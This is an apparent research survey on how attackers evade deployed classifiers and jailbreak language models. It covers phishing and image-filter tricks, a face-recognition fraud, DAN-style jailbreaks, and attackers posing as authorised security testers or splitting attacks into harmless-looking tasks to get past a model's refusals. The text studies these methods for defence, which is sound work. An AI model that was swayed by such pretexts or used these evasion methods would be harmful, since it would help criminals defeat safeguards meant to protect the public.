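Criminals who attack ordinary software also need skill and time to write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a particular flaw, but they can reuse it with very little effort. In *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021) start from the finding that mass attacks used only about 100 of the 50,000 flaws in public databases. They propose that attackers avoid writing a new exploit while the old one is still profitable.

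In their model, an attacker's exploits work on a share $\theta$ of $N$ computers, and that number shrinks at a rate $\lambda$ as owners install updates. A new exploit would cost him $C$ and increase the share to $\theta'$. If each computer earns him $r$ and he discounts future income at a rate $\delta$, the best time to introduce the new exploit is

$$T^* = \frac{1}{\delta}\log\left(\frac{C}{r} - \frac{\delta}{\lambda+\delta}(\theta'-\theta)N\right)$$

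The attacker waits longer to write a new exploit if it is expensive, and less time if each computer earns him more or if the exploit gives him access to many new computers. A second exploit for the same version of a program gives him access to no new computers, so he has little reason to write it. Faster updates also lengthen the wait, because the new exploit would earn money for a shorter time. If the exploit's cost $C$ falls to zero, the model becomes the usual one, in which the attacker exploits every flaw he can.

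Allodi and colleagues tested these predictions on attacks that Symantec's security software detected on more than a million computers over periods of up to three years. They checked whether the later of two attacks on similar computers used the same flaw as the earlier one. The later attack was more likely to use the same flaw than a different one until the two were about 800 days apart. Even at 1,000 days, about 20% of the pairs used the same flaw.

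Attackers also rarely used more than one exploit for each version of a program. The clearest exception was a pair of flaws in Internet Explorer 7, where the code for exploiting one was essentially the code for the other with the variables renamed. The second exploit took almost no extra work, which supports the explanation that attackers avoid writing new exploits because of the effort involved. If so, the long delays could shorten if new exploits became easy to write.

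In an earlier version of the work, *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (2015), Allodi and Massacci found that an exploit lasted about two years before another replaced it. How quickly new exploits arrived depended on how often the software was updated, not on how long attackers had known about the flaw. The model of cost and gain would predict this if attackers had to find new exploits because updates closed off the old ones.

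A bias in the records probably makes attackers look slower than they were. Symantec could count an attack only if its software recognised it, so a new exploit might go unnoticed for some time. Allodi and colleagues acknowledge other explanations for the delays, such as a shortage of people who can write exploits. The data, which they collected in 2013, covers only software flaws. It shows that a large population of criminals left most known flaws unused, but it doesn't show how long they would wait before tailoring an attack to a classifier.

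### Where an attacker's money goes

Software updates reach computers slowly. Allodi and colleagues cite a study that found patching 90% of vulnerable machines could take more than six months. But a company that runs its classifier on its own servers can change it for everyone at once, which gives the attacker much less time to recover his costs.

Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, made this argument in a July 2022 Twitter exchange that Apruzzese and colleagues reproduce. He wrote that the expensive part of an attack is building a tool that produces many different malicious files with no telltale feature in common, not computing an adversarial example. He bet that Sophos would block most of the published attacks within a few hours if someone used them on a large scale, in a way that would force the attacker to rewrite his tool.

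Berlin offered a bet rather than test results, and as a vendor he had an obvious interest in the answer. Battista Biggio, who has researched such attacks for many years, replied that his team's changes to files, such as adding sections, are perfectly legitimate and so might not be so easy to block. He added that the team had never claimed to beat a complete antivirus product. Apruzzese and colleagues think both men had a point, because Berlin was talking about large-scale attacks and researchers usually study subtle ones. An attacker who needs to get only one file into one company might finish before Sophos noticed anything.

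If Berlin is right about which parts of an attack are expensive, the argument over white-box access matters less for malware than it seems to. Giving a tester the weights would lower the cost of only the part that is already cheap. A company would therefore learn little from the resulting score about what an attack would cost a criminal, whether or not he could obtain the weights.

### The 2021 phishing contest

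Researchers often measure the effort an attack takes by counting queries. Apruzzese and colleagues had records of a contest that shows this can be misleading. Contestants were given the code of ten phishing pages and had to get the pages past seven machine learning detectors without changing the pages' appearance. Each detector returned the probability that a page was phishing, and anything below 0.1 counted as an evasion. Contestants could not see how the detectors worked, but they could send unlimited queries. Ties went to the contestant who had sent fewer queries.

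Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors during the 42 days of the contest:

| Team | Queries | First submission | Last submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two scientists from Kaspersky | 320 | Day 31 | Day 42 |
| Runners-up | 343 | Day 31 | Day 41 |
| A lone contestant | 608 | Day 5 | Day 12 |
| Fourth-placed team | 9,982 | Day 17 | Day 42 |

The Kaspersky pair's attack used 47% fewer queries than the lone contestant's and 97% fewer than the fourth-placed team's. But the pair finished 30 days after the lone contestant, and they kept their query count low by making elaborate changes to the pages, which took considerable expertise. The fourth-placed team appears to have automated its search, which used thousands of queries but probably took little of the team's time.

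A better measure would add human effort to the cost formula that Debenedetti and colleagues proposed:

$$\text{cost} = w h + Q_{\text{total}}\cdot c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}}\cdot c_{\text{flagged}}$$

where $h$ is the number of hours people spend on the attack and $w$ is what an hour of their time is worth. The contest ranked teams on $Q_{\text{total}}$ alone. At $1.50 per thousand queries, the top of the range that commercial services charged in the tests of Blacklight, the 9,662 queries between first and fourth place would have cost about $14.50. That buys two hours of work at the minimum wage, and much less of a security expert's time. An attacker who is free to send queries would be foolish to economise on them as the winners did.

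Queries matter more to an attacker if they can get him banned, which could not happen in the contest. If a service flagged every query and closed an account after seven, the fourth-placed team would have needed about 1,400 accounts and the Kaspersky pair 46. Query counts are therefore a reasonable measure of how difficult an attack is when the service is well monitored, but a poor one when it answers everybody.

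Elapsed time is also an unreliable measure of effort. Apruzzese and colleagues put the winners' time at eight times the lone contestant's, although two people working for 42 days spend only seven times as long as one person working for 12. Both figures assume that the pair worked throughout the contest, but the pair described their approach as "wait-and-see". They submitted nothing until day 31, and on the last day, seven hours after the runners-up had finished, they sent in nine pages that beat every detector. If they worked only from day 31, they spent at most 24 person-days, twice the lone contestant's maximum. They may have worked before then, but the organisers recorded submissions, not hours, so nobody outside the team knows the true figure.

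Waiting helped the winners because the scores were public. From day 12 everyone knew that a perfect result was possible and that winning would take fewer than 608 queries. The pair said they first considered training a copy of the detectors, which takes many queries, but gave up the idea when they saw how few the leader had used. Apruzzese and colleagues doubt some details of this account, but they think the pair might well have copied the detectors if the scores had not been public. The low query counts at the top of the table are partly due to the contest's rules, which penalised queries but not labour.

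The winning attack in a 2020 malware contest run by the same organisers was even simpler. The best defence, which included a layer meant to catch people probing it with queries, stopped 77% of the malicious files that contestants submitted. The winning attackers used a well-known trick, hiding each of their 50 files inside another program. This got all 50 past every detector, so they had no reason to use a harder method such as computing gradients.

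### Attackers who break the pattern

Florêncio and Herley's model excludes attackers who want revenge or fame, attackers who know their victim, and well-funded groups that pursue a particular organisation for months. Such attackers still have limited time and money. Apruzzese and colleagues make the same point about governments, and ask researchers who assume unlimited resources to say so. But an attacker who isn't after money can skip much of the work. If he only wants a screenshot to prove that he got in, he can stop once he has access, while a thief still has to turn that access into money, which is the hardest part.

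An attacker's gain can be a poor guide to the harm he does. A vandal may earn nothing from destroying files that were worth a fortune to their owner. With ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, the loss can fall on someone other than the company that supplied the defense. Apruzzese and colleagues describe a case in which a criminal gets past a malware detector and the detector's customer pays the ransom. The company that made the detector may lose almost nothing, because its contract or insurance covers it. It then has little financial reason to prepare for rare and expensive attacks, however much they would cost its customers.

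Very valuable targets challenge the model less, because it predicts that they will attract tailored attacks even while crude ones still work. Criminals who attack chip-and-PIN payment cards, for instance, keep only a few exploits but update them quickly, according to research that Allodi and colleagues cite. A bank that can expect such attackers cannot judge what it will face by the habits of ordinary spammers.

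Copying is the strongest reason to doubt that tailored attacks will stay rare, because only one person has to pay to develop an attack. Suppose that, of the $4,000 in the earlier example, $3,900 went on designing the attack and $100 on running it. If 1,000 spammers share the design cost, each pays about $104 in total. The tailored attack is then a better choice than the crude trick for every spammer who would have attacked anyway, and it becomes worthwhile for anyone who expects to gain more than $173. If the designer gives the method away, as people often do with jailbreaks, each spammer pays only the $100 running cost.

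Yet copying was already normal in the period the Symantec records cover. Most mass attackers took their exploits from a common pool or rented them, and the pool still changed slowly. Sharing spreads old methods as easily as new ones, and someone still has to want to develop the next one. Popular methods also tend to become less profitable. Several criminals may rob the same victims, which leaves less for each, and an attack that reaches millions of people is hard for defenders to miss. The harm a shared attack does therefore depends largely on whether defenders can block it faster than it spreads.

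## How attackers have evaded deployed classifiers

If attackers choose the easiest method that works, most of the evasions companies find in their records should be crude. This is hard to check, because few companies let researchers see those records and a successful evasion may leave no trace in them. Some of the most direct evidence comes from a security company with a detector for phishing pages, the fake login pages criminals use to collect passwords.

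### A month of phishing pages

The detector runs several image classifiers on screenshots of web pages. They examine features such as the logo, the input forms and the page's resemblance to a genuine site, and the system scores how likely the page is to be phishing. It blocks or allows most pages automatically. Human analysts review pages with uncertain scores, and their decisions help improve the system.

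Apruzzese and colleagues searched the detector's records for July 2022, looking only at imitations of the 40 websites that phishers copied most. The system analysed hundreds of thousands of pages that month and marked 9,174 as uncertain. Two of the researchers checked the screenshots for possible adversarial examples and stopped once they had 100 candidates, after viewing about 4,600 pages. They discarded the others because the detector's uncertainty had a more ordinary cause, such as a new logo or a site like Netflix that keeps changing its background.

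They then worked out what had probably confused the detector on each of the 100 pages. Many pages used more than one trick, so the counts add up to 147.

| Trick | Pages out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Several forms or images, overlaid or in a grid | 10 |
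| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised login wording, such as "Passwrd" | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

Most of these tricks make it harder for software to recognise which company the page imitates. Phishers have used blurring, cropping and stretching against text-recognition software for decades. The tricks worked to some extent, since the detector could not block these pages without human help. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that the attackers probably did not compute gradients, because they had easier methods that worked. The researchers have published the screenshots, so others can check their interpretation.

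They also admit that they cannot prove how a phisher made any given page. He might have used an algorithm or an educated guess to blur a logo, and they say the only way to find out is to ask him. Some of the pages may not be deliberate evasions, since a careless phisher could have copied a poor-quality logo.

### What the phishing study could not see

The study's main weakness is that it sampled only pages with uncertain scores, so it was less likely to find the attacks that succeeded most completely. Suppose, using invented thresholds, that the detector blocks pages scoring above 0.9, allows those below 0.1 and sends the rest to analysts. If a phisher lowers his page's score from 0.95 to 0.5, the page ends up in the sample. If he lowers it to 0.05, the detector allows the page and no analyst sees it.

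This matters most for the attacks that the study was looking for. An attacker who follows a gradient can lower the score as far as he wants, whereas someone who just blurs a logo will often get an intermediate score. In the 2021 phishing contest, an evasion counted only if the score fell below 0.1, so with the thresholds above, none of the winning pages would have reached an analyst. To find such pages in real traffic, researchers would have to examine a random sample of what the detector had allowed, and most of that would be harmless.

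The researchers also chose their candidates by eye, so they could have missed changes too small to see, though they might have noticed an ordinary-looking phishing page that still confused the detector. The number of pages is also small. If 3% of evasive pages came from gradient attacks, a random sample of 100 would contain none of them about 5% of the time ($0.97^{100} \approx 0.048$).

The study is therefore good evidence that phishers use simple tricks against a commercial classifier, but much weaker evidence that they rarely use anything else.

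### Altered images on Chinese social media

In *Stealthy Porn*, Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019) searched a much larger collection specifically for gradient attacks. They studied pornographic advertisements on the Chinese forum Baidu Tieba and the Chinese microblogging site Sina Weibo. Both sites forbid pornographic images, so advertisers alter them to evade automatic filters while keeping them recognisable to customers.

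The team collected about 4.04 million images between March and August 2018. Their search tool picked out images containing text or a QR code, since an advertisement has to show customers where to go. It then located any people and checked each one separately for sexual content, which made it harder to evade with changes elsewhere in the image. Finally, it ran the suspicious images through four detectors, from Google, Baidu, Yahoo and Clarifai, and kept those that at least one detector missed.

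This left 4,353 images. Noise was the most common alteration (48.9% of images), followed by covering part of the body (34.8%), rotation (24.9%) and blurring (19.0%). A few advertisers changed the colours, added a texture such as a brick wall, or made the picture partly transparent. Advertisers combined at least three kinds of alteration in 816 images.

All four detectors missed 35.6% of the images. People using visible, unsophisticated changes had therefore produced more than 1,500 images that four well-known detectors could not recognise. The 35.6% is not the chance that an altered image would evade all four, because the sample excludes images that all four caught, which the tool had already thrown away, and images that the platforms removed before the team could collect them.

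Yuan and colleagues then looked for images with almost invisible changes that had passed all four detectors, and found none. To check that their tool could find such images, they made 200 with a standard gradient attack on Yahoo's detector, whose weights are public. All 200 evaded Yahoo's detector, and the tool caught 196 of them. They conclude that the advertisers probably relied on a fixed set of tricks rather than gradients.

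This control makes their negative result stronger than the phishing study's. However, the researchers looked only for images that beat all four detectors. They could have missed an advertiser who attacked a single filter, because an image optimised against one detector might not have fooled the other three. The data also come from 2018 and from two platforms in one country.

In a smaller search of Twitter, the team found 6 such advertisements among 80,000 images, or about one in 13,000, compared with about one in 930 on the Chinese platforms. They attribute the difference to stricter censorship in China, which gives advertisers more reason to disguise their images. The model of cost and gain would predict this, but the two searches were too different for an exact comparison.

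### How the advertisers adapted

The advertisers used simple methods, but they had clearly designed some of them around particular software. Of the 1,430 QR codes in the advertisements, 595 were unreadable to a popular open-source scanner but readable in WeChat, the messaging app that customers would use. The advertisers also disguised the names of messaging services, for example by replacing "QQ" with the Chinese word for penguin, which is QQ's logo.

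Over three months, one advertising campaign on Tieba used 1,314 accounts to post 1,325 images, of which 1,238 were versions of the same picture with different noise, blurring, covering, transparency or colours. An advertiser who posts hundreds of versions can see which ones stay up and make more like them without knowing how the filter works, although the records do not show whether this one did. Advertisers were apparently willing to lose accounts, since by the end of August Baidu had banned or deleted 2,748 of the 3,080 Tieba accounts that had posted such advertisements.

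An attacker can learn quite a lot about a classifier by trial and error. Yuan and colleagues altered 250 ordinary pornographic pictures and tested them on Google's and Yahoo's detectors. Turning a picture by 90 or 180 degrees hardly helped, but turning it by 45 degrees made it much harder to detect. Tinting it green worked better than tinting it red, probably because both detectors relied partly on skin colour. A little noise worked nearly as well as a lot. An advertiser with a photo editor and access to the detector could discover any of this in an afternoon.

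### Good words in spam and malware

Spammers can use a similar method called the good word attack. A simple spam filter gives each word a positive weight if it is common in spam and a negative one if it is common in legitimate mail, then adds up the weights. Suppose a message scores 6 and the filter blocks anything above 2. If the spammer adds five words with a weight of −1 each, the score falls to 1 and the message gets through.

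For a filter like this, the list of word weights is the gradient. A spammer who keeps adding words and watching which messages arrive is estimating some of those weights, so adapting by hand differs from computing a gradient partly in efficiency. An attacker working by hand can find a few useful words, but would struggle to find thousands of tiny changes to an image that work only in combination.

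The same weakness appeared years later in a malware detector. Raff and colleagues describe how two security researchers, Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini, reverse-engineered an antivirus product from Cylance. The product contained a list that helped it avoid false alarms on legitimate software. The researchers copied pieces of text used by that list into malicious files, which the detector then rated as harmless. They needed access to the product but not to gradients.

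This case weakens the view that secrecy and ordinary security measures are enough, because antivirus companies sell their products to home users and anyone can buy a copy and examine it. Raff and colleagues, who advise most companies against paying for robust models, consider robust machine learning one of the few workable remedies here. However, researchers found the weakness, and the case does not show that criminals had used it.

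Crude attacks can also be hard to stop. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) describe reviewing deployed systems with millions of users, to which they had full access. They concluded that unsophisticated attacks were more likely than adversarial examples and "just as hard to defend against". Many weaknesses came from the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models, so making each model more accurate would not have removed them. They also found that attackers seldom succeeded on the first attempt, even when they knew the software and the models' weights thoroughly, which adds to the case for blocking users after repeated failures.

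### What the incident databases contain

Public databases cover many more systems than these studies do, but in much less detail. The AI Incident Database indexes harms and near-harms from deployed AI systems. When Apruzzese and colleagues searched it in August 2022, it held more than 1,600 reports. The keyword "evasion" returned 2 results and "adversarial machine learning" returned 6.

These counts are weak evidence that such attacks are rare. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* notes that the database relies on public media reports and probably misses many incidents. An evasion reaches the news only if somebody notices and discloses it, and the reporter may describe it as fraud or spam without using either keyword.

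The database has since grown a great deal, with incidents numbered up to 1,618 by the end of July (AI Incident Database, 2026). That figure isn't comparable with the 1,600 reports of 2022, because several reports can cover one incident. Part of the growth comes from more thorough searching. Atherton (2026) reports in *AI Incident Roundup* that many of the 109 incidents added from February to April were older events the database had missed, especially ones reported in languages other than English. The larger total therefore doesn't show that attacks on classifiers have become more common.

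MITRE, an American non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the government, keeps a more specialised collection called ATLAS. It describes how people have attacked AI systems, step by step. MITRE ATLAS (2021) listed 15 case studies in October of that year, and MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) put the number at 33 four years later. Many readers take these cases for crimes, but ATLAS also includes demonstrations by researchers and by red teams, whose job is to attack a system in order to test it. Eight cases that involve evading a classifier, or a leak that could have helped someone to do so, divide as follows:

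| Target | Who did it | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| China's tax system | Criminals | Showed a face-recognition system fake videos of other people |
| Cylance malware detector | Security researchers | Added text that the product associated with safe software |
| Proofpoint spam filter | Security researchers | Trained a copy on leaked scores |
| Clearview AI | Security researchers | Found exposed source code |
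| Kaspersky malware detector | Kaspersky's researchers | Trained a copy on the detector's answers |
| Microsoft Azure service | A red team | Used the model and its data to optimise inputs |
| Commercial face-identification service | MITRE's red team | Tried to cause a particular false match by physical means |
| Identity checks on mobile phones | The biometrics company iProov's red team | Showed the checks a face-swapped video |

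Of these cases, only the tax fraud was a crime. The Azure exercise comes closest to the usual white-box test. According to PromptRiskDB, a website that republishes ATLAS's records, the red team prepared its inputs offline and then replayed them successfully against the live service. The exercise shows that such an attack can work on a real product when the attacker has the model, but the attackers in this case were testers.

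These eight cases are not a random sample of attacks. Criminals rarely publish their successes, so the real share of crimes could be much higher than one in eight. ATLAS's grades also don't measure how common a technique is, because a single real incident is enough for the highest grade. Since 2025, ATLAS has called a technique "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in an exercise on a realistic system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident.

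### The Chinese tax fraud

China's tax authority issues official invoices to track payments and discourage tax evasion. To send them, a company's representative had to prove his identity by face recognition. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* describes how a criminal group in Shanghai got around this check:

1. They bought high-definition photographs and personal information on a black market.
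2. They used an app to turn each photograph into a video in which the person nodded, blinked and opened their mouth. These are the movements that a face-recognition system asks for to make sure that a live person is present.
3. They ran the check on a modified phone whose camera did not start. The phone sent the prepared video to the system instead.
4. Once the system had accepted the identity, their shell company could issue fake invoices to clients.

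Prosecutors charged two people, surnamed Wu and Zhou, who had operated since 2018. In what appears to be the same case, the journalist 袁 (2021) reported that the offenders had also helped others get past face checks in government, security, payment and shopping apps. Once they had worked out the method, they could sell it for use on other systems.

Later accounts have exaggerated what the fraud earned. MITRE (2023) cites it as an adversarial attack that caused losses of more than $77 million, and Raff and colleagues write that the attackers obtained that sum. But the prosecutors' figure of 500 million yuan, or about $76 million, was the face value of the fake invoices, and the group earned only what clients paid for them. The newspaper put those earnings at "millions of yuan".

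Whether this counts as an attack on machine learning depends on how broadly one uses the term. Eykholt and colleagues call it a real case of adversarial evasion, though closer to brute force, since the fraudsters could apparently retry as often as they liked without penalty. The face comparison may have worked correctly, because the video really did show the person whose identity the fraudsters had stolen, but the check that a live person was in front of the camera failed. A model trained to withstand tiny pixel changes would probably have accepted the same video. Raff and colleagues suggest that the tax authority should instead have asked people to register in person and given them a cryptographic key.

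Criminals were evading identity checks well before the published demonstrations. SecurityBrief's *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (2025) reports that ATLAS added iProov's test in December 2025. iProov used face-swapping tools and virtual camera software to pass identity checks in a test environment. The Shanghai group had passed real checks in much the same way seven years earlier.

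### Tailored attacks without gradients

The Shanghai group designed their videos around the movements the tax system required, and the advertisers on Tieba drew QR codes that WeChat could read but other scanners could not. Both attacks were adaptive, and neither needed the model's weights. The record supports the worst-case standard's assumption that attackers will tailor their methods to a defence when they have something to gain. It gives much less support to the assumption that they have access to gradients, since the people known to have used gradients in these cases were researchers and testers.

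This evidence is unavoidably biased, because investigators can recognise a blurred logo or a fake video much more easily than an optimised image. Most of it also dates from before 2023, when attackers generally needed the skill to run optimisation methods themselves. The evidence can't establish how often criminals use these methods now.

The altered advertisements also support Gilmer and colleagues' criticism that the usual image test allows only tiny changes. About a quarter of the ones Yuan and colleagues found used rotation, and rotating a picture by 45 degrees changes many of its pixels by far more than 8 brightness levels.

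## How people have jailbroken and manipulated deployed language models

Until late 2022, evading a deployed classifier took skill or at least patience. The advertisers on Tieba had to edit a picture, post it and wait to see whether it stayed up. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released that November, gave the public a system they could probe in plain words. A user can ask for something forbidden, read the refusal within seconds, reword the request and try again. If the new wording works, the user can post it online for thousands of others to copy.

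Jailbreaking a model through wording alone is an adaptive attack that needs neither gradients nor weights. The user knows that the developer has trained the model to refuse certain requests, and he words his prompts to get around that training. Refusals help him because models often explain them, whereas a spam filter gives no reasons. He also gets what he asked for as soon as the model answers, while a phisher who evades a filter still has to trick someone and turn a stolen password into money.

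### How a crowd searches for jailbreaks

When people share jailbreaks, their short attempts combine into one long search. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) describes this process on JailbreakChat, a website active from early 2023 to 2024. The site listed jailbreak prompts with a gap where users could insert their own requests. Users voted for prompts that worked and against those that didn't, and the most popular appeared at the top. People could therefore build on the best earlier attempts, much as the automated search of Nasr and colleagues repeatedly rewrote its most promising attempts.

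A crowd can also get around limits on individual accounts. Suppose, to invent some figures, that each new wording has one chance in 10,000 of working and that the provider closes an account after ten attempts. One person's chance of success is about 0.1%. If 10,000 people each make ten attempts, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{100{,}000} \approx 99.995\%$$

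The true figure would be lower because people copy one another, so their attempts are not independent. But bans that make a lone attacker's search harder give much less protection when one person can share a working jailbreak with everyone. The provider can still block a jailbreak once it becomes public, so the risk from sharing depends heavily on how long shared prompts keep working and how easily someone can repair them.

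### What people shared in 2023

For *Do Anything Now* (2023), Shen, Chen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites and in public datasets between December 2022 and December 2023. Of these, 1,405 were jailbreaks. In the best-known kind, the user asked ChatGPT to play a character called DAN, short for "do anything now", who did not have to follow OpenAI's rules.

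Shen and colleagues grouped jailbreaks with similar wording and found 131 groups, which they call "communities". About nine in ten contained fewer than nine prompts. On average, these small groups came from two accounts and lasted 42 days, while the 11 larger ones came from 24 accounts and lasted 208 days. The researchers think effective prompts attracted people who copied and varied them, while the rest soon disappeared.

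To test the prompts, the team combined five from each of the 11 large families with 390 questions that OpenAI's rules forbade the model to answer. On GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, the prompts succeeded 69% of the time on average, and 37 of the 55 succeeded more than 80% of the time. Some of that success was not due to the jailbreaks, because the questions included requests for legal opinions, financial advice and political campaign material, which the model often answered without one.

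Five of the prompts worked more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the earliest of them had been online for over 240 days. It may not have worked that whole time, because the team tested versions of both models from March 2023, while OpenAI kept updating the versions most people used.

OpenAI's updates did have an effect. On the version of ChatGPT that it released in November 2023, 71% of the prompts succeeded less than 10% of the time. Shen and colleagues then changed a few words in the most effective prompts:

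| Share of words changed | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 47.7% |
| 1% | 51.7% |
| 5% | 77.8% |
| 10% | 85.7% |

Changing 10% of a jailbreak of average length means changing roughly 40 words, which a person could do in a few minutes. The update had apparently taught the model to recognise familiar wording without removing the weakness that the wording exploited. Testing only the old prompts would have suggested that OpenAI had fixed most of the problem.

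Public collections can also be out of date. Some Discord users asked others not to share their prompts on public sites, so that OpenAI would not notice them. One family of prompts that began on Discord took 142 days to reach Reddit.

### How fast shared jailbreaks change

How quickly jailbreaks change matters to a company as much as how often they succeed. Piet and colleagues assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 ordinary requests from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month of data and did not update it. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% at first to 5.5% nine months later.

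They then retrained the detector every week on its own labels instead of human ones. This reduced the share of jailbreaks it missed from 4% to 0.3%, while it wrongly flagged 0.1% of ordinary requests. Shared jailbreaks had changed slowly enough that each week's detector could still detect most of the next week's prompts. Allodi and colleagues found that criminals also kept using old software exploits for years.

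However, Piet and colleagues assume that attackers don't know about the detector and don't try to evade it. They also leave out attacks that take several messages or are optimised by an algorithm. Many of their jailbreaks come from JailbreakChat, sampled in proportion to users' votes, so popular prompts count most. The 0.3% is therefore a good estimate of how such a detector handles people who copy jailbreaks, but it could be far too low for someone who writes their own and tests each one against the detector. A company needs both figures, since copiers are probably much more numerous.

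### Community jailbreaks in 2025

Newer models resist copied prompts better. In *PrompTrend*, Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) gathered 198 attacks from Discord, Reddit, GitHub and other forums between January and May 2025. They rewrote each one in 71 ways, for instance by translating it, encoding it or adding an emotional appeal, and tried every version on nine commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Only 2.0% of the attempts clearly succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.6% for GPT-4.5 to 4.1% for Claude 4 Sonnet.

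The fall from 69% in 2023 to 2% in 2025 exaggerates the progress. Shen and colleagues chose prompts from the most popular families, whereas Gasmi and colleagues averaged over all their rewritten versions, and the rewriting had probably spoiled many prompts that worked. An attacker needs only one version to succeed. If each of the 71 versions had an independent 2% chance of success, at least one would work about 76% of the time ($1-0.98^{71} \approx 0.76$). If the successes were concentrated in a few prompts, that probability would be much lower.

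The 2% figure is also uncertain. Another 44.9% of the answers were ambiguous or partly complied with the request. Elsewhere the paper gives success rates of 11% for attacks rated low risk and 17% for those rated moderate, which are hard to reconcile with an overall rate of 2%. The safest conclusion is that a jailbreak copied from a forum usually failed on these models, but it is unclear how often a persistent user would have succeeded.

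Emotional manipulation was the most successful method, working 4.9% of the time, while a simple letter-substitution code worked 1.2% of the time. Success also varied by model, and only about one method in six succeeded more than 2% of the time on several model families. Users therefore have reason to tailor their prompts to a particular model, which is easy to do in conversation.

### Curious users and criminals

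Most people who write jailbreaks don't seem to be criminals. *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023), an interview study of people who attack language models, found that they did it out of curiosity, for fun, or because they worried about the technology. Some played games with the models, and some enjoyed the attention, including one whose post about a funny ChatGPT answer reached about 100,000 people. In Shen and colleagues' data, 632 of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks did so only once.

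Much of the activity is harmless even in communities that attract rule-breakers. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) covers 2.2 million conversations, including some from a public hacking event at the DEF CON security conference. Most conversations in a sample read for the paper, drawn from the communities most interested in jailbreaking, were not jailbreak attempts. People asked general knowledge questions or explored what the system could do, perhaps in preparation for an attack.

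The number of jailbreaks is therefore a poor measure of how many people intend harm. But hobbyists matter to a company's security because they design attacks for free and criminals can copy them. A few hobbyists are also very persistent. Shen and colleagues found 28 accounts that had refined jailbreaks for more than 100 days. The most active account shared 36 jailbreaks over 250 days and moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and Google's Bard as those appeared.

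Criminals could copy all this work, but they seem to have made limited use of it. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) studied a collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. It found a lot of interest in language models but little disruption of the technical side of cybercrime. Beginners found ready-made hacking scripts more useful than a chatbot's code. Most of those who adopted AI used ordinary commercial products, mainly for work that criminals had already automated, such as running fake social media accounts and manipulating search results.

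Hughes and colleagues also found encouraging signs that the models' safeguards limit harm, and they consider the role of jailbroken models as hacking instructors overstated. One explanation is that jailbreaks, though free, give most criminals little that they couldn't already get. If a criminal can download a script that does the job, even a small chance of a refusal or a closed account is a reason not to use the model.

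The study by Hughes and colleagues is better evidence about criminals than any laboratory test of jailbreaks, but it covers only some of them. It leaves out governments and serious organised crime, and criminals who have found a profitable method have good reason not to discuss it on a forum. The study appeared in March 2026, so it can't show what criminals would do with the more capable models released later that year.

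### What developers say about malicious users

The companies that run the models can read conversations that users never post on forums. In January 2025 Google reported that government-backed hackers from more than 20 countries had used Gemini, mostly for research, coding help and writing. A few had tried to get past its safeguards with slightly changed public jailbreaks, and had failed. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that malicious users were mainly adding AI to their old methods to work faster.

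Some attackers adapted to a model's refusals by inventing better excuses. In November 2025 Google described a hacker whom Gemini had refused to help attack a compromised system. He then falsely claimed to be taking part in a hacking competition, got useful answers, and kept using the same excuse.

The same month, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that it called GTG-1002 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators used Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations, and broke into a few. They told the model they worked for a security firm carrying out authorised tests, and they divided the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. A safeguard that checks each request separately has little to detect in such a case. To notice the attack, a company has to compare requests over time, as stateful detection does for images.

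How much the group gained from this is disputed. Hughes and colleagues note that Anthropic described attackers using the model to run common open-source tools on a larger scale, not to invent new techniques. They also cite a rebuttal that points to a high failure rate. Anthropic said that the model sometimes claimed to have obtained login details that did not work.

Reports like these deserve some caution. Hughes and colleagues point out that security companies have an incentive to present small experiments as a major trend, and that the AI companies generally don't publish the data behind their reports. A developer can also describe only the malicious users it has identified, and it is most likely to miss the most skilful liars, whose requests look like a security firm's ordinary work.

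With those limits, the cases suggest that well-funded attackers can succeed with methods that any user could try. The attackers needed a believable story and the patience to revise it. A fixed list of known jailbreaks would probably not have included their stories, but a tester could have invented them without access to the model's weights.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 a jailbreak found by researchers led Anthropic to withdraw a leading model for almost three weeks. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. It gave a few partners Claude Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model but fewer safeguards. On 12 June the US government placed export controls on both, barring foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

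According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers. They had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. In an early statement, which Willison (2026) reproduced, Anthropic said that the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

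Anthropic considers the jailbreak minor. It says that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. A user would therefore have gained little from using this jailbreak to defeat Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but its reasoning about what a jailbreak adds is sound. It has since proposed rating jailbreaks partly by how much they add to what a user could already do with available tools.

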